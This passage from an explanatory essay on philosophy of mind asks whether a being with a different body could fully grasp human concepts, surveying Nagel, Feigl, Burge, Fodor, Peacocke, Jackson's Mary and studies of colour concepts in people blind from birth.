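# Whether a rational being with a different body could fully grasp human concepts

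## The question and the terms it turns on

Concepts are the components of thought that let a being think of something in a certain way, for example as red or as cowardly. Philosophers of mind disagree about how far human concepts depend on having a human body and a human life. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel wrote that a Martian scientist with no understanding of visual perception could understand rainbows, lightning and clouds as physical phenomena, but would never be able to understand the human concepts of rainbow, lightning or cloud.

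Nagel uses "Martian" to mean any intelligent extraterrestrial "totally different from us". He grants that a Martian can find out what lightning is and what causes it, because lightning has a nature beyond its visual appearance. People identify lightning by sight, but an investigator with other senses can detect the same electrical discharge in another way. Two species can therefore refer to the same event and agree on its physical description without either knowing how it appears to the other. Nagel even allows that Martians might learn more about the human brain than people ever will.

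Nagel denies that the Martian could ever share the human way of thinking about these things or understand the place they occupy in the world as it appears to people. His "never" is open to challenge, because a meteorologist blind from birth can reason well about lightning, and most people would credit her with the concept. Whether they would be right depends on what it takes to have a concept, and philosophers disagree about that. The range of concepts the claim covers is also open to dispute. An essay in the magazine Skeptic, presented as a restatement of Nagel's argument, holds that only mental concepts, such as anger or memory, require the thinker to have been in the state concerned, and it exempts concepts of colour and shape. On that reading, the Martian could have the concept of a rainbow and would lack only the concept of seeing one.

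### The bat

Nagel bases the denial on the example that gave his essay its title. On his account, a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be that creature. He assumes that bats are conscious. Most bats navigate by sonar. They emit rapid, high-frequency shrieks, and their brains compare the shrieks with the echoes to determine an object's distance, size, shape, motion and texture. No human sense works like this. Someone can try to imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and spending the day upside down in an attic, but this shows at best what it would be like for that person to behave as a bat behaves, not what it is like for the bat. Imagining additions to human experience or subtractions from it does not help, because the imagination can draw only on human experience. People can form what he calls a schematic conception, on which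 bats perceive what lies ahead of them in three dimensions and feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, but they cannot conceive the specific character of those experiences.

Nagel's Martian example reverses the roles. Martians might be unable to conceive of human experience because of how their minds are built, but Nagel points out that they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. Humans know that there is, because they have the experience.

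Nagel qualified the point, though the bat's fame has somewhat obscured this. His "point of view" is a type that sufficiently similar creatures share, rather than something private to one individual, and similarity comes in degrees. He notes that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that anyone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine the much finer sonar of a bat. A partial likeness would then bring a partial understanding, and the "never" of the rainbow remark would fit only a being with no relevant likeness at all. Nor was Nagel setting out a theory of concepts. Nagel (2024), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the reissue of the essay as a book, describes the bat as "just a subsidiary step" towards his main conclusion, that the subjectivity of consciousness is an obstacle to reducing the mental to the physical. The step still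 concerns concepts, because he held that people cannot even form a conception of a bat's experience, let alone know what it is like, without taking up the bat's point of view at least roughly.

### Three questions in one

The puzzle about the Martian contains three questions. Do a being's body, drives and social life shape which concepts are directly meaningful to it? Could a being have all the information about a human concept and still lack the feeling that goes with it? And if something is missing, could explanation supply it? People often confuse these questions, although answering one doesn't settle the others.

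A concept is directly meaningful to a mind when the mind can see the concept's point from its own life, without an explanation. A creature that gets hungry, for example, can see why it might want a concept of food. Colour is different for someone who has never seen. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which Connolly and colleagues asked blind participants to name the colours of fruits and vegetables. Most did so with high accuracy, but the blind participants did not use colour when asked to sort the same kinds of things into groups. Sorting is a rough test, and a few participants did not know the colours well, but the result suggests that someone can know facts about a property without finding it a natural way to group things. Social life can give a concept some of the point that the body does not. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research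 on abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind person matching a shirt to a pair of trousers. The wearer cannot see the colours, but other people will judge the wearer by them.

The clearest illustration of the question about information and feeling is another Martian, which the philosopher Herbert Feigl described in 1958 in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry. Feigl, borrowing the case from the physicist Arthur Eddington, imagined a Martian entirely without compassion or piety watching people commemorate an armistice. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the Martian could predict everything the crowd would do and say, including their solemn expressions. The Martian would still lack the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings. More facts about the ceremony would not help, because the Martian already has the facts it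 needs to predict the whole event. Since Feigl only assumes this ability, the case shows at most that predicting behavior is different from having the feelings. It leaves open whether a mind could ever predict that well without them.

Other gaps can be closed completely by telling someone a fact. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the school bus. Most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, and they can only have learnt this because somebody stated it. But no one has yet devised a sentence that fully conveys to them how yellow looks. Even Nagel, who hoped for an objective way of describing experience, expected any attempt to explain sight to a person blind from birth to reach a limit eventually. Whether explanation can supply what is missing therefore depends on what is missing,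 so we need more precise terms than "understands" and "does not understand".

### Detached and substantial understanding

Detached understanding is the ability to describe a human concept, draw inferences from it and predict how people will use it, without having the experiences or motives behind that use. Feigl's Martian has this ability in full. Substantial understanding is detached understanding plus whatever else a person ordinarily brings to the concept. These are working labels, not established terms, and they leave open which of the two counts as "really" having the concept. Someone could hold that detached understanding is all there is to having a concept, and that the rest only accompanies it.

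The additions are of three kinds. The first is felt grasp, which consists in having had the relevant experience or being able to re-create it in imagination. The second is motivational pull, the concept's influence on what the thinker cares about and does. A person who thinks of a dog as dangerous is, other things being equal, inclined to keep away from it. The third is the ability to extend the concept to new cases unaided, as people do when they recognise a kind of cowardice that nobody has pointed out to them. How much each matters varies with the concept. Red has almost no motivational pull, so a person who had seen red and felt no urge about it would lack nothing significant, whereas a person who could identify every danger but never felt moved to get out of the way would lack a good deal.

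These can separate within a single person. The clearest evidence comes from pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage in which patients say they are in pain, often intense pain, but are not distressed by it and have no urge to avoid its cause. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel presented a patient who reacted weakly or not at all to pricks, pinches and blows from hard objects, and never tried to get away from the investigator. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases since then at about 30. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, also cites a later group of six patients who showed no withdrawal and no appropriate emotional response to painful stimuli. Five of the six did not react to verbal threats either, and the patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Yet all six could perceive the stimulus and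 identify it as painful, so they had the sensation and could apply the word without feeling the pull.

How clean this separation is remains disputed. Some patients report that the pain seems not to belong to them, and the philosopher Colin Klein has proposed that asymbolia is a form of depersonalization, a sense of detachment from one's own experience. If he is right, the feel of the pain has changed along with its power to move the patient, so felt grasp is not fully intact. Gerrans accepts much of Klein's revision but looks for a different account of the brain processes involved. By contrast, patients who underwent lobotomy for chronic pain reported that its intensity and nature had not changed. Their automatic reactions to a harmful stimulus were intact or even exaggerated, but neither the pain nor the prospect of more of it troubled them. Motivational pull therefore has at least two parts,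 reacting automatically to pain and caring about it. Milder versions occur without surgery. According to *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative*, people with major depression or post-traumatic stress disorder may describe a pain as present but emotionally distant. All these cases are limited as evidence about a Martian, because patients who lose the pull of pain through injury or illness may well have learnt what "pain" means while pain still hurt. Their cases show that the parts can separate later, but not whether anyone could acquire the concept without them.

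Someone can also have a felt grasp of a concept without being able to apply it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. Marianna has lived in entirely black and white surroundings. She then moves to a place with abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but sees no sky, landscape or bananas. She now knows what it is like to see blue. But if she is shown a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and asked which matches the cloudless sky as other people see it, she cannot tell, and she may well guess red. A friend could clear this up by telling her which slide it is.

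There is experimental evidence for the converse, extension without felt grasp. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours each of 60 man-made objects probably has. Having many colours serves a purpose in half of the objects, such as a fairy tale book or fruit candies, and is irrelevant or distracting in the rest, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers. Both groups estimated more colours for the objects where colour serves a purpose. The blind participants' rankings correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at 0.59 on average, against 0.72 for a second sighted group, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The blind group's estimates also correlated very closely (0.82) with other people's ratings of how much colour helps each object do its job. One blind participant reasoned that fairy tale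 books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

Here, people who have never seen colour extended a concept of it by thinking about why somebody would make a thing colourful. They may have heard some of these objects described, so we can't say they did this entirely unaided. Counting colours is also easier for a blind person than judging whether a particular sunset is more red than orange.

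### The beings that serve as test cases

Nobody has met a rational being with a wholly different body, so the debate relies on substitutes, which differ in the human features they lack. An imagined Martian has a body and a life of its own, but a philosopher can stipulate that it lacks human senses or human sentiments, whichever is under discussion.

A bodiless or all-powerful mind is a more extreme case than a rational being with a different body. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad described a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited mathematical skill and the power to perceive the structure of atoms. He argued that it could work out exactly what ammonia does to the lining of a human nose but could not predict what ammonia smells like. His argument depends on the reader agreeing that the archangel would not know the smell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument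 Against Physicalism* observes that an opponent can deny this, which leaves the two sides at an impasse.

Humans who lack a sense or a feeling, such as people born blind or unable to feel pain, are useful cases because they exist and can answer questions, sometimes in surprising ways. But they share most other human drives and grew up among humans, so they can teach us much more about the effects of a single absence than about a being that differs from us in nearly every way.

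Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, come closer to that condition, since a model trained only on text has no body or senses. Hauptman and colleagues put their colour questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, a 2023 model that later ones have overtaken. Its estimates matched those of blind and sighted people at about 0.5, below the level at which the human groups matched each other. But its training text came from people with bodies, many of whom had looked at fairy tale books, so nobody can tell from its score what a mind without such text would have worked out for itself.

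## What it takes to have a concept

Feigl's Martian could predict every solemn face at a ceremony without feeling anything itself. Whether it had the concept of solemnity depends on what having a concept requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Some look at how a thinker's use of a word depends on other people, and others at what causes the thought. Still others ask which inferences the thinker accepts, or whether it can tell things that fall under the concept from things that don't.

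To compare the standards, suppose that a rational visitor from another planet gets all its energy from sunlight and has never needed food or felt anything like hunger. It has learnt English and discusses human hunger flawlessly. It knows that people get hungry some hours after a meal, that hunger is unpleasant and makes some people irritable, and that a person can want dessert without being hungry.

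### Using a word as others use it

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a patient with many beliefs about arthritis. He correctly believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. But he also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

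Most people would say that this man had a false belief about arthritis, and so credit him with the concept even though he did not know a fact found in any dictionary. Burge then imagines the patient living exactly the same life, with the same words, pains and mental images, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. There the word does not mean arthritis, and the patient has no other way of acquiring the concept, so none of his thoughts are about arthritis. His thoughts differ between the two situations even though his body, behavior and sensations do not. Burge attributes the difference to the patient's society.

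Deference is the usual name for having a concept this way, by using a word as one's community or its experts do despite understanding it incompletely. Burge's wider thesis, that what people think depends partly on their surroundings, met resistance at first. By the early 21st century, few philosophers denied it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*.

The visitor passes this test easily, even though it has never been hungry. It uses "hunger" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and it would accept correction if it misused the word. Burge's story shows that feeling what other people feel is not enough to have their concept, since the patient has the same pains in both communities. But it doesn't show that feeling is never necessary. A doctor can diagnose arthritis without having had it, but some philosophers doubt that deference works as well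 for concepts of colour or pain.

### A causal link to the thing

The philosopher Jerry Fodor looked to the world, rather than the community, for the link between a mental symbol, the inner counterpart of a word, and the property it refers to. *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (Greenberg, 2007) sets out the theory he published in 1990. In this theory, a symbol refers to a property if it is a law that the property causes the symbol to occur, and if every other law about what causes the symbol depends on this one, while this one depends on none of them.

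The dependence condition is meant to allow for mistakes. A fox at dusk may make someone think "dog", but only because dogs make her think "dog". Dogs would still have that effect if no fox ever had. Her symbol therefore means dog, and she made a mistake in applying it to the fox.

The theory's main strength here is that it places no condition on how a concept is linked to what it is about. It can therefore explain how two thinkers with different senses and very different beliefs can think about the same thing, as people and Nagel's Martian do with lightning. The visitor doesn't feel hunger, but people's hunger still makes it think of hunger, through what they say and do.

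The visitor's symbol might refer to something that usually accompanies hunger, such as talk about hunger. One could test this by showing the visitor a dieter who stares at the bread while insisting that she isn't hungry. If the visitor concludes that she is hungry, it treats talk only as a sign of hunger, so its symbol's link to talk depends on its link to hunger, as the theory requires. A being that discusses hunger flawlessly would presumably get this right, so it probably passes. This is uncertain partly because Greenberg doubts that the laws behind people's thoughts really fit this pattern.

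Fodor's *Having Concepts* gives a simpler account, on which having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs as such. Someone who thinks about Granny's favourite animals does not thereby show that she has the concept, even if those animals are dogs, because she may not be thinking of them as dogs.

Fodor's formula requires the visitor to be able to think about hunger as such, meaning as hunger and not only as the state that makes people look for food. The formula offers no way to tell which the visitor is doing, and Fodor did not want one. He was attacking what he called "concept pragmatism", the view that having a concept consists in knowing something or being able to do something. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that an ability to think about dogs is still an ability, which makes Fodor's account another form of pragmatism. On the question about hunger, the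 formula mostly restates the disagreement, because the two sides will also disagree about whether the visitor can think about hunger as such.

### Accepting the right inferences

Christopher Peacocke, who wrote *A Study of Concepts* (1992), is one of the philosophers Fodor had in mind. His clearest example is the concept expressed by "and". Someone who has it will infer "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and will infer either part from the combined statement. Peacocke requires that the thinker find these inferences compelling because of their form, without further argument.

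Understanding "and" seems to require only recognizing the inferences it allows. A person who accepted that it was raining and cold but saw no reason to accept that it was cold would not have the concept. This requirement includes nothing about the body, so a rational being with any kind of body could meet it.

Fodor thought the account was circular even for "and". He argued that people find the inference compelling because they already know that "and" expresses conjunction, so they must have the concept before they can pass the test. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) makes the same charge. Concepts less tidy than "and" raise a second problem. If a woman swallowed a tree, she swallowed a plant, and this seems to follow from what a tree is. Grown trees are also taller than an inch, but a person could get that wrong and still be thinking about trees. The theory needs a principle for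 separating inferences that belong to the concept from those that rest on ordinary facts, and Fodor denied that anyone had found one.

Whether the visitor has the concept of hunger depends on which steps in reasoning the principle counts. The visitor accepts every inference from one thought to another that a person would accept, such as the step from "she has eaten nothing since yesterday" to "she is probably hungry". But theories of this kind can also count steps from an experience to a judgment. For concepts like red, Peacocke requires a thinker to apply the concept to things because they look red. If hunger works the same way, having the concept includes judging "I am hungry" because one feels hungry, and the visitor has never done that.

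Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, reports the philosopher Wayne Davis's counterexample to the requirement for red. Someone who has worn green sunglasses long enough to adapt to them will correctly judge that things are red even though they look green to her. The example shows that a person can apply the concept without having the matching experience at that moment. It does little to show that the visitor could have the concept, since the wearer had it before she put the sunglasses on and had presumably seen red things.

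### Telling instances apart

Many psychologists use a more practical standard. Fodor quotes Paul Bloom's summary of the consensus in cognitive science that knowing a word's meaning involves being able to tell what it applies to from what it doesn't. This standard suits experiments because infants and animals can sort things without speaking. Sorting also tests whether a thinker can apply a concept to things in the world, which fluent conversation doesn't test.

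Having the concept DOG cannot require telling every dog from everything else, because some dogs are too far away for anyone to detect and others died long ago and left no trace. By that standard, Fodor remarks, "only God has the concept DOG". A sensible standard requires only the ability to sort typical instances in good conditions.

The visitor might talk well about hunger and still be unable to pick out the hungry people in a canteen. Suppose it can pick them out, from skipped meals, growling stomachs and glances at other people's plates. It might even do better than most humans, who often fail to notice that someone else is hungry. But people also sort their own states, and can usually tell hunger from thirst or nausea without observing themselves from outside. The visitor has no such states to sort, so it can meet the standard only for other people's hunger.

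Even if the visitor sorts cases correctly, it may not have the human concept. If dogs were the only things that barked, someone could sort dogs from other animals by their barking and have only the concept of a thing that barks. Fodor raises the same worry about pain, since a person who sorts by pain behavior may have only the concept of that behavior. The visitor can partly answer this worry by getting unusual cases right, such as recognizing that an actor who plays a starving man just after lunch is not hungry. But unusual cases cannot settle the matter completely. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles exactly when it has three sides, so sorting triangles from other figures cannot show whether someone is thinking about the angles or the sides. Likewise, if the feeling of hunger and some condition of the human body always occurred together, perfect sorting would not show which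 of them the visitor had in mind.

### Possession and mastery

So the visitor meets the deference standard and probably the causal one. It meets the inference and sorting standards where they concern other people's hunger, but fails wherever they require hunger of its own. The result is mixed partly because "having a concept" has two senses. In the weaker sense, a person has a concept if she can have thoughts that involve it. In the stronger sense, she has mastered it, meaning that she understands it well enough to apply it correctly without relying on others. Greenberg keeps "having" for the weaker sense and describes mastery as a set of dispositions that amount to an unspoken appreciation of what makes the concept the one it is.

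Someone who has mastered the concept of a dog in this sense may still misjudge a dog when drunk or short-sighted, know little about dogs, or be unable to put her understanding into words.

People nevertheless often have thoughts involving concepts they have not mastered. Greenberg's best example is Isaac Newton, who had thoughts, often correct ones, about the mathematical limits of particular series. Newton gave confused explanations of what a limit is, and he could not defer to an expert because nobody then fully understood the concept. Verdejo makes a similar point about John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, who believed that atoms cannot be divided. People today say that Dalton was wrong about atoms, and they could not disagree with him about atoms if he had been thinking about something else.

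Peacocke resisted this conclusion in 1992. He accepted that a sentence such as "he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" could be true, but held that such sentences follow the conventions for reporting beliefs and do not show that the man possesses the concept. Verdejo replies that Burge meant to describe the man's own state of mind, not just how others may talk about him. Peacocke's later work seems to allow that someone can possess a concept while only partly understanding it.

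If Burge and Verdejo are right, a visitor can have a concept while badly misunderstanding what it refers to. Suppose a second visitor thinks that hunger is a mild illness that people catch from one another around noon. It means by "hunger" what English speakers mean, and it will change its mind if they correct it. This deference gives it the concept, since its mistake is still about hunger. Greenberg notes that deference plausibly takes some minimal knowledge, such as the word's grammatical category and roughly what kind of thing it refers to, but the second visitor has that much. Both visitors have the concept by this standard, so meeting it doesn't show whether the flawless first visitor is missing something.

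Greenberg also argues that a person can have a concept and defer to others' corrections without having mastered it. Someone who would correct her use of "jazz" if a mistake were pointed out may misapply the word for years if nobody does so. Greenberg tentatively proposes that having a concept means being answerable to its standards, whether or not one is disposed to meet them. On this view, the visitor is answerable to the human standard for hunger but may or may not meet it.

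That question is about mastery, and philosophers can disagree about what mastering the concept of hunger requires. Greenberg suggests that mastering some concepts may require sensitivity to a property, with the taste concept "salty" as a possible example. Mastering "cruel" may require a disposition to see an act's cruelty as a reason against doing it. If hunger is like "salty", the visitor has the concept but hasn't mastered it, even if it talks about hunger well, whereas if hunger is more like "arthritis", the visitor has already mastered it.

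### Three readings of "fully"

Fully grasping a concept takes more than having it, but how much more depends on who sets the standard. Verdejo holds that the standard for full mastery varies with context, and quotes Davis's remark that it must be "something short of omniscience". "Fully" can be read in at least three ways.

Fully grasping a concept might mean grasping it as well as an expert does. The experts on hunger are physiologists, who know which hormones rise before a meal and how the brain responds to them. The visitor could learn what they know, and would then grasp hunger more fully than almost every human. This reading has odd results for everyday concepts. Many people don't know that sponges are animals, and it would be strange to conclude that they don't properly grasp what an animal is. Expertise also goes out of date, as Dalton's did.

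A thinker might instead grasp a concept as well as an ordinary adult does. Judged by performance, the visitor succeeds, because it can say and infer everything about hunger that an ordinary adult can. But the adult has also been hungry, and whether the visitor falls short depends on whether that experience is part of her grasp of the concept or only helped her to learn it.

On the most demanding reading, having a concept requires everything that any human brings to it. For hunger, that includes the feeling, the urge to eat, and the dread of going without food that people who have starved feel. The visitor plainly fails by this standard, which is also the one that makes Nagel's claim that a Martian could never understand certain human concepts easiest to defend.

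If fully grasping the concept of hunger required knowing every form of it, no human would grasp it fully. Someone who has only ever waited for a late lunch doesn't know hunger as a famine survivor does, and the survivor may not know it as a person on a religious fast does. Fodor raises a broader problem for holism, the view that everything a person believes about a thing helps determine her concept of it. Nearly everyone has some eccentric beliefs about nearly everything, so if holism were true, no two people would share a concept, and no one would keep the same concept for long, because beliefs change all the time. Two people couldn't even disagree about hunger, since they would be talking about different things. A being with a different body would then be unable to grasp human concepts fully, but so would every human, so its body wouldn't explain the failure.

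One can reply that humans differ less from one another than from the visitor, or differ in another way. The person who waited for lunch has felt hungry, so she can try to imagine a stronger hunger that lasts for weeks. She may get famine badly wrong, but she has something to start from. The visitor has no such experience. If Nagel is right that imagination can only work with the experience a creature already has, trying harder won't help the visitor imagine hunger.

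The reply works well for hunger, but not for every concept. A person blind from birth has no experience of colour to scale up, so she is in the visitor's position with respect to how red looks. Differences of kind therefore exist among humans too. But she has fewer such gaps than the visitor, because she has been hungry, frightened and embarrassed like anyone else, while the visitor may lack the starting point for most of what people feel. The claim that the visitor's position is unlike any human's is therefore plausible only for human concepts taken together.

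The reply also changes the reading it defends, which now requires only what nearly all humans bring to a concept, rather than everything that any human brings. For hunger, this includes having felt hungry and wanted to eat because of it. Most people meet that standard, but the visitor does not. Fodor would ask how anyone can separate this common core from the rest, and he also rejected the suggestion that people's concepts need only be similar rather than the same. These are serious objections to a theory of what makes a concept the concept it is, but they matter less when comparing two thinkers. Even if the list of what most people bring to the concept of hunger is imprecise, a being that has never felt hungry or wanted food lacks the main items on it.

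Theories of concepts disagree about whether those items are part of the concept or merely accompany it in human beings. On Fodor's theory they are not part of it, since a thinker can have the right causal link to hunger without them. Concept empiricists hold that some or all concepts can be fully grasped only by someone who has had the matching experience, and they would count the feeling of hunger as part of the concept.

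## Concepts of colour and pain in those who never sensed them

Concept empiricism looks most convincing for colour, because a person who has never seen a colour seems to lack something that no lesson could supply. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 story about Mary, a brilliant neurophysiologist who has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings. From black-and-white books and television, she has learnt every physical fact about what happens when people see colours, including the causes and effects of each brain state. One day she leaves and looks at a ripe tomato.

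### Jackson's argument as an argument about concepts

Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the view that all facts, including facts about minds, are physical. He assumed that Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision before she leaves. He argued that she learns what it is like to see red when she sees the tomato, so her earlier knowledge must have been incomplete. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that some facts about people are not physical and that physicalism is false.

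Daniel Dennett rejects the premise that Mary learns something. He thinks readers fail to imagine what knowing every physical fact would involve, and that a Mary who knew them all would recognise that a blue banana was the wrong colour if someone handed her one. Most philosophers accept that she learns something but disagree about what it is. Jackson himself later gave up the argument.

Many physicalists say that Mary gains a concept when she sees the tomato. Before then, she cannot form the thought that she might express as "so this is what seeing red is like". She has the intelligence and the physical facts, so they conclude that she lacks a component of the thought. Philosophers call that component a phenomenal concept, meaning a concept of an experience in terms of what having it is like. On this view, Mary already knew that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state, and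 she now has a second way of thinking about that state. Similarly, an astronomer who knows Venus only as the morning star can come to think of it as the evening star too. This view is consistent with physicalism, because Mary already knew the fact that she now thinks about in a new way. But if they are right, a mind can have all the physical information about an experience and still lack a human concept of it.

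Mary has used the word "red" all her life, and she knows that tomatoes are red and that drivers stop at red lights. By most standards for having a concept, she has the concept of red. She lacks at most the narrower concept of how red looks, and it takes a further argument to show that this is part of the concept of red.

### Abilities in place of information

In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something but denied that it is information. He held that knowing what it is like to see red is the ability to remember, imagine and recognize the experience. A lecture cannot give someone these abilities, just as it cannot teach someone to ride a bicycle, and nobody thinks cycling involves non-physical facts. The philosopher BonJour, in *What Is It Like to Be a Human (Instead of a Bat)?*, quotes a similar reply from Paul Churchland, who suggested that Mary gains a representation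 of redness in some medium more basic than language, or the ability to make certain sensory discriminations.

Critics have found cases where someone seems to have the knowledge without the abilities. While a man looks at a very specific shade of red, he knows what it is like to see that shade. A minute later he may be unable to call it to mind or pick it out from similar shades on a paint chart. Brian Loar pointed out that what Mary learns can also serve as a premise. She can reason that if seeing red is like this, then seeing orange is probably something like it too. An ability, such as the ability to ride a bicycle, cannot be used as a premise.

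Lewis's reply matters more to physicalism than to whether Mary fully grasps the concept of how red looks. Mastering a concept plausibly includes having some abilities, so even if Lewis is right that Mary had all the information, she would still have lacked part of what sighted people bring to the concept. The difference between information and ability matters mainly for how she could get the missing part, since no one can give her an ability by stating it, as they could a fact.

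Churchland also suggested that Mary might come to know what seeing colour is like by imagining it. She has seen black, white and grey, and if she learnt to identify her own brain states as she had them, she might work out what the states involved in seeing colour would be like. Jackson answered that if physicalism were true, she would already know and would not need to imagine it. Whoever is right about physicalism, Mary is an easier case than Nagel's Martian, because she can work from human eyes, a human brain and a lifetime of seeing greys, and a being without sight has none of these.

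### Whether Mary had the concept all along

Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis even though he thought he had it in his thigh. In 2009 the philosophers Derek Ball and Michael Tye separately used the same reasoning to argue that Mary has the concept of what it is like to see red before she leaves. She can wonder what seeing red is like, and believe that it is more like seeing orange than seeing green. She shares a language with people who have seen these colours, and she would defer to them if they told her she was wrong. After seeing the tomato, she might say that she had always wondered what seeing red was like and that now she knows. That remark makes sense only if she could already think about what she now knows. Ball and Tye concluded that the phenomenal concepts physicalists had relied on, which a person can have only after having the experience, do not exist.

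Gabriel Rabin and Torin Alter replied that deference gives Mary the concept but not mastery of it. Her understanding of seeing red may be as poor as the patient's understanding of arthritis. Jackson can then restart his argument from the claim that complete physical information did not give her mastery. An important difference between the cases is that the doctor corrected the patient with one sentence, while Mary has already read every relevant sentence about the brain.

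This reply needs an account of mastery that doesn't define it as having had the experience. The ordinary test is whether someone can apply the concept correctly without help. Mary fails it on her first day outside if someone shows her a red card and a green card without naming the colours. But she could pass it by scanning her own brain for the state she knows people are in when they see red. Marianna, who had seen blue but couldn't match it to the sky, fails a similar test even though she has had the experience. So correct application is not a close guide to whether someone has the felt grasp, and anyone who thinks mastery requires the felt grasp has to argue for that separately.

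Deference also requires someone to defer to. Mary can borrow her concept of red from people who have seen it, and so could a Martian who learnt English, but a planet of eyeless scientists who had never met a sighted creature would have no one to borrow it from.

### The Martian who reads brains

BonJour thinks Mary's own experience distracts from the argument, because readers start asking what she could imagine. He replaces her with a Martian scientist who has different senses and knows every physical fact about human beings. The Martian monitors BonJour's brain while BonJour looks at a green lawn and later at a red fire engine.

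To make the task easier, BonJour then supposes that the Martian has the same colour experiences, perhaps when listening to music, and therefore has the concepts of them. He also supposes that God whispers to the Martian which two experiences BonJour had, without saying which came first. The Martian now only has to match each experience to a brain state. BonJour argues that he still can't, because everything the Martian knows about the structure and causes of the two states is compatible with either match.

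BonJour extends the argument to ordinary thoughts. In his example, he thinks about dogs in general while the Martian, who has the same conception of dogs, examines his brain state. He denies that the Martian could tell that the thought is about dogs rather than cats, radishes or free will. He argues that ideas such as hairiness and barking do not appear in a description of neurons, and that nobody can define them in terms of neurons. He also considers the proposal that a concept is fixed entirely by its inferential links to other concepts, and that the Martian might work out these links from the causal links between brain states. He objects that two different sets of concepts could have the same pattern of links, and that a system could have the right pattern by accident while representing nothing.

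If BonJour is right, the trouble extends beyond sensations. But his Martian already has the concepts of green and of dogs, and only cannot tell from a person's brain which one that person is using. This is a difficulty in knowing other minds, and a being could have it while fully grasping every human concept.

BonJour also requires the Martian to deduce the answer rather than extrapolate or guess. A less restricted Martian could ask people what they were thinking, record their brains as they answered, and use the records to interpret new subjects. He would sometimes be wrong, but people have no proof of what others are thinking either. If Burge is right, the Martian should also examine the thinker's surroundings. BonJour accepts some of this but insists that thoughts also have an inner content, because otherwise people could not tell by introspection what they were thinking about.

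### What people blind from birth know about colour

No one has raised a child the way Jackson's Mary was raised, but psychologists have studied people born blind. Unlike Mary, these people have never seen even grey, and they don't know every physical fact about vision. John Locke thought that such a person could learn to call marigolds yellow while supposing that "yellow" referred to how a marigold feels.

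*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied. Kelli knew that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden and milk was white. Young blind children also understand that a person can look without seeing.

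Blind adults also know a lot about how visual words differ in meaning. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) compared how 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people understood verbs of perception and verbs for giving off light or sound. Both groups distinguished staring, which is intense and prolonged, from peeking, which is brief. They also distinguished a flash, which is intense and may repeat, from a glow, which is dim and steady.

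Similarity between colours is a harder subject, because it seems to depend on how the colours look. Marmor (1978) describes results in which blind people's judgments divided colour names into warm and cool groups, with a lot of variation between individuals, whereas sighted people's judgments can reproduce the whole colour wheel. Later work found finer knowledge among blind people. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 adults blind from birth and 15 sighted adults rated how natural it sounds to call one object redder than another. Both groups found this most natural for two red mugs, less natural for a red mug and a purple one, and least for a red mug and a blue one. The similarity of the colours affected the sighted group's ratings more.

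Locke might reply that blind people have memorized such facts without understanding them. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this by asking blind and sighted adults what colours things are, why they have those colours, and how likely two things of the same kind are to share a colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups explained objects' colours in similar ways, and both judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Rosen describes the work in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*.

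The researchers also described objects nobody had heard of. *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, in The Brighter Side of News, gives the examples of a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. Asked how likely another gem or gadget was to have the same colour, blind and sighted participants gave matching judgments. No one could have memorized the answers, so the blind participants must have reasoned from an understanding of what colour is and what it is for. Mary would also do well on these questions, which are the kind Locke thought a blind person would never master.

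### Where blind and sighted people part

*Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts* (Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill, 2007) reports that blind people can name the colours of fruits but do not sort fruits by colour. Participants heard the names of three things and picked the odd one out, an implicit judgment that did not require them to mention colour. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* gives the example of a banana, a pineapple and a lime. Blind and sighted people's choices did not differ for household items, where colour matters less. Overall, the two groups' judgments of how similar common objects are still correlated above 0.88.

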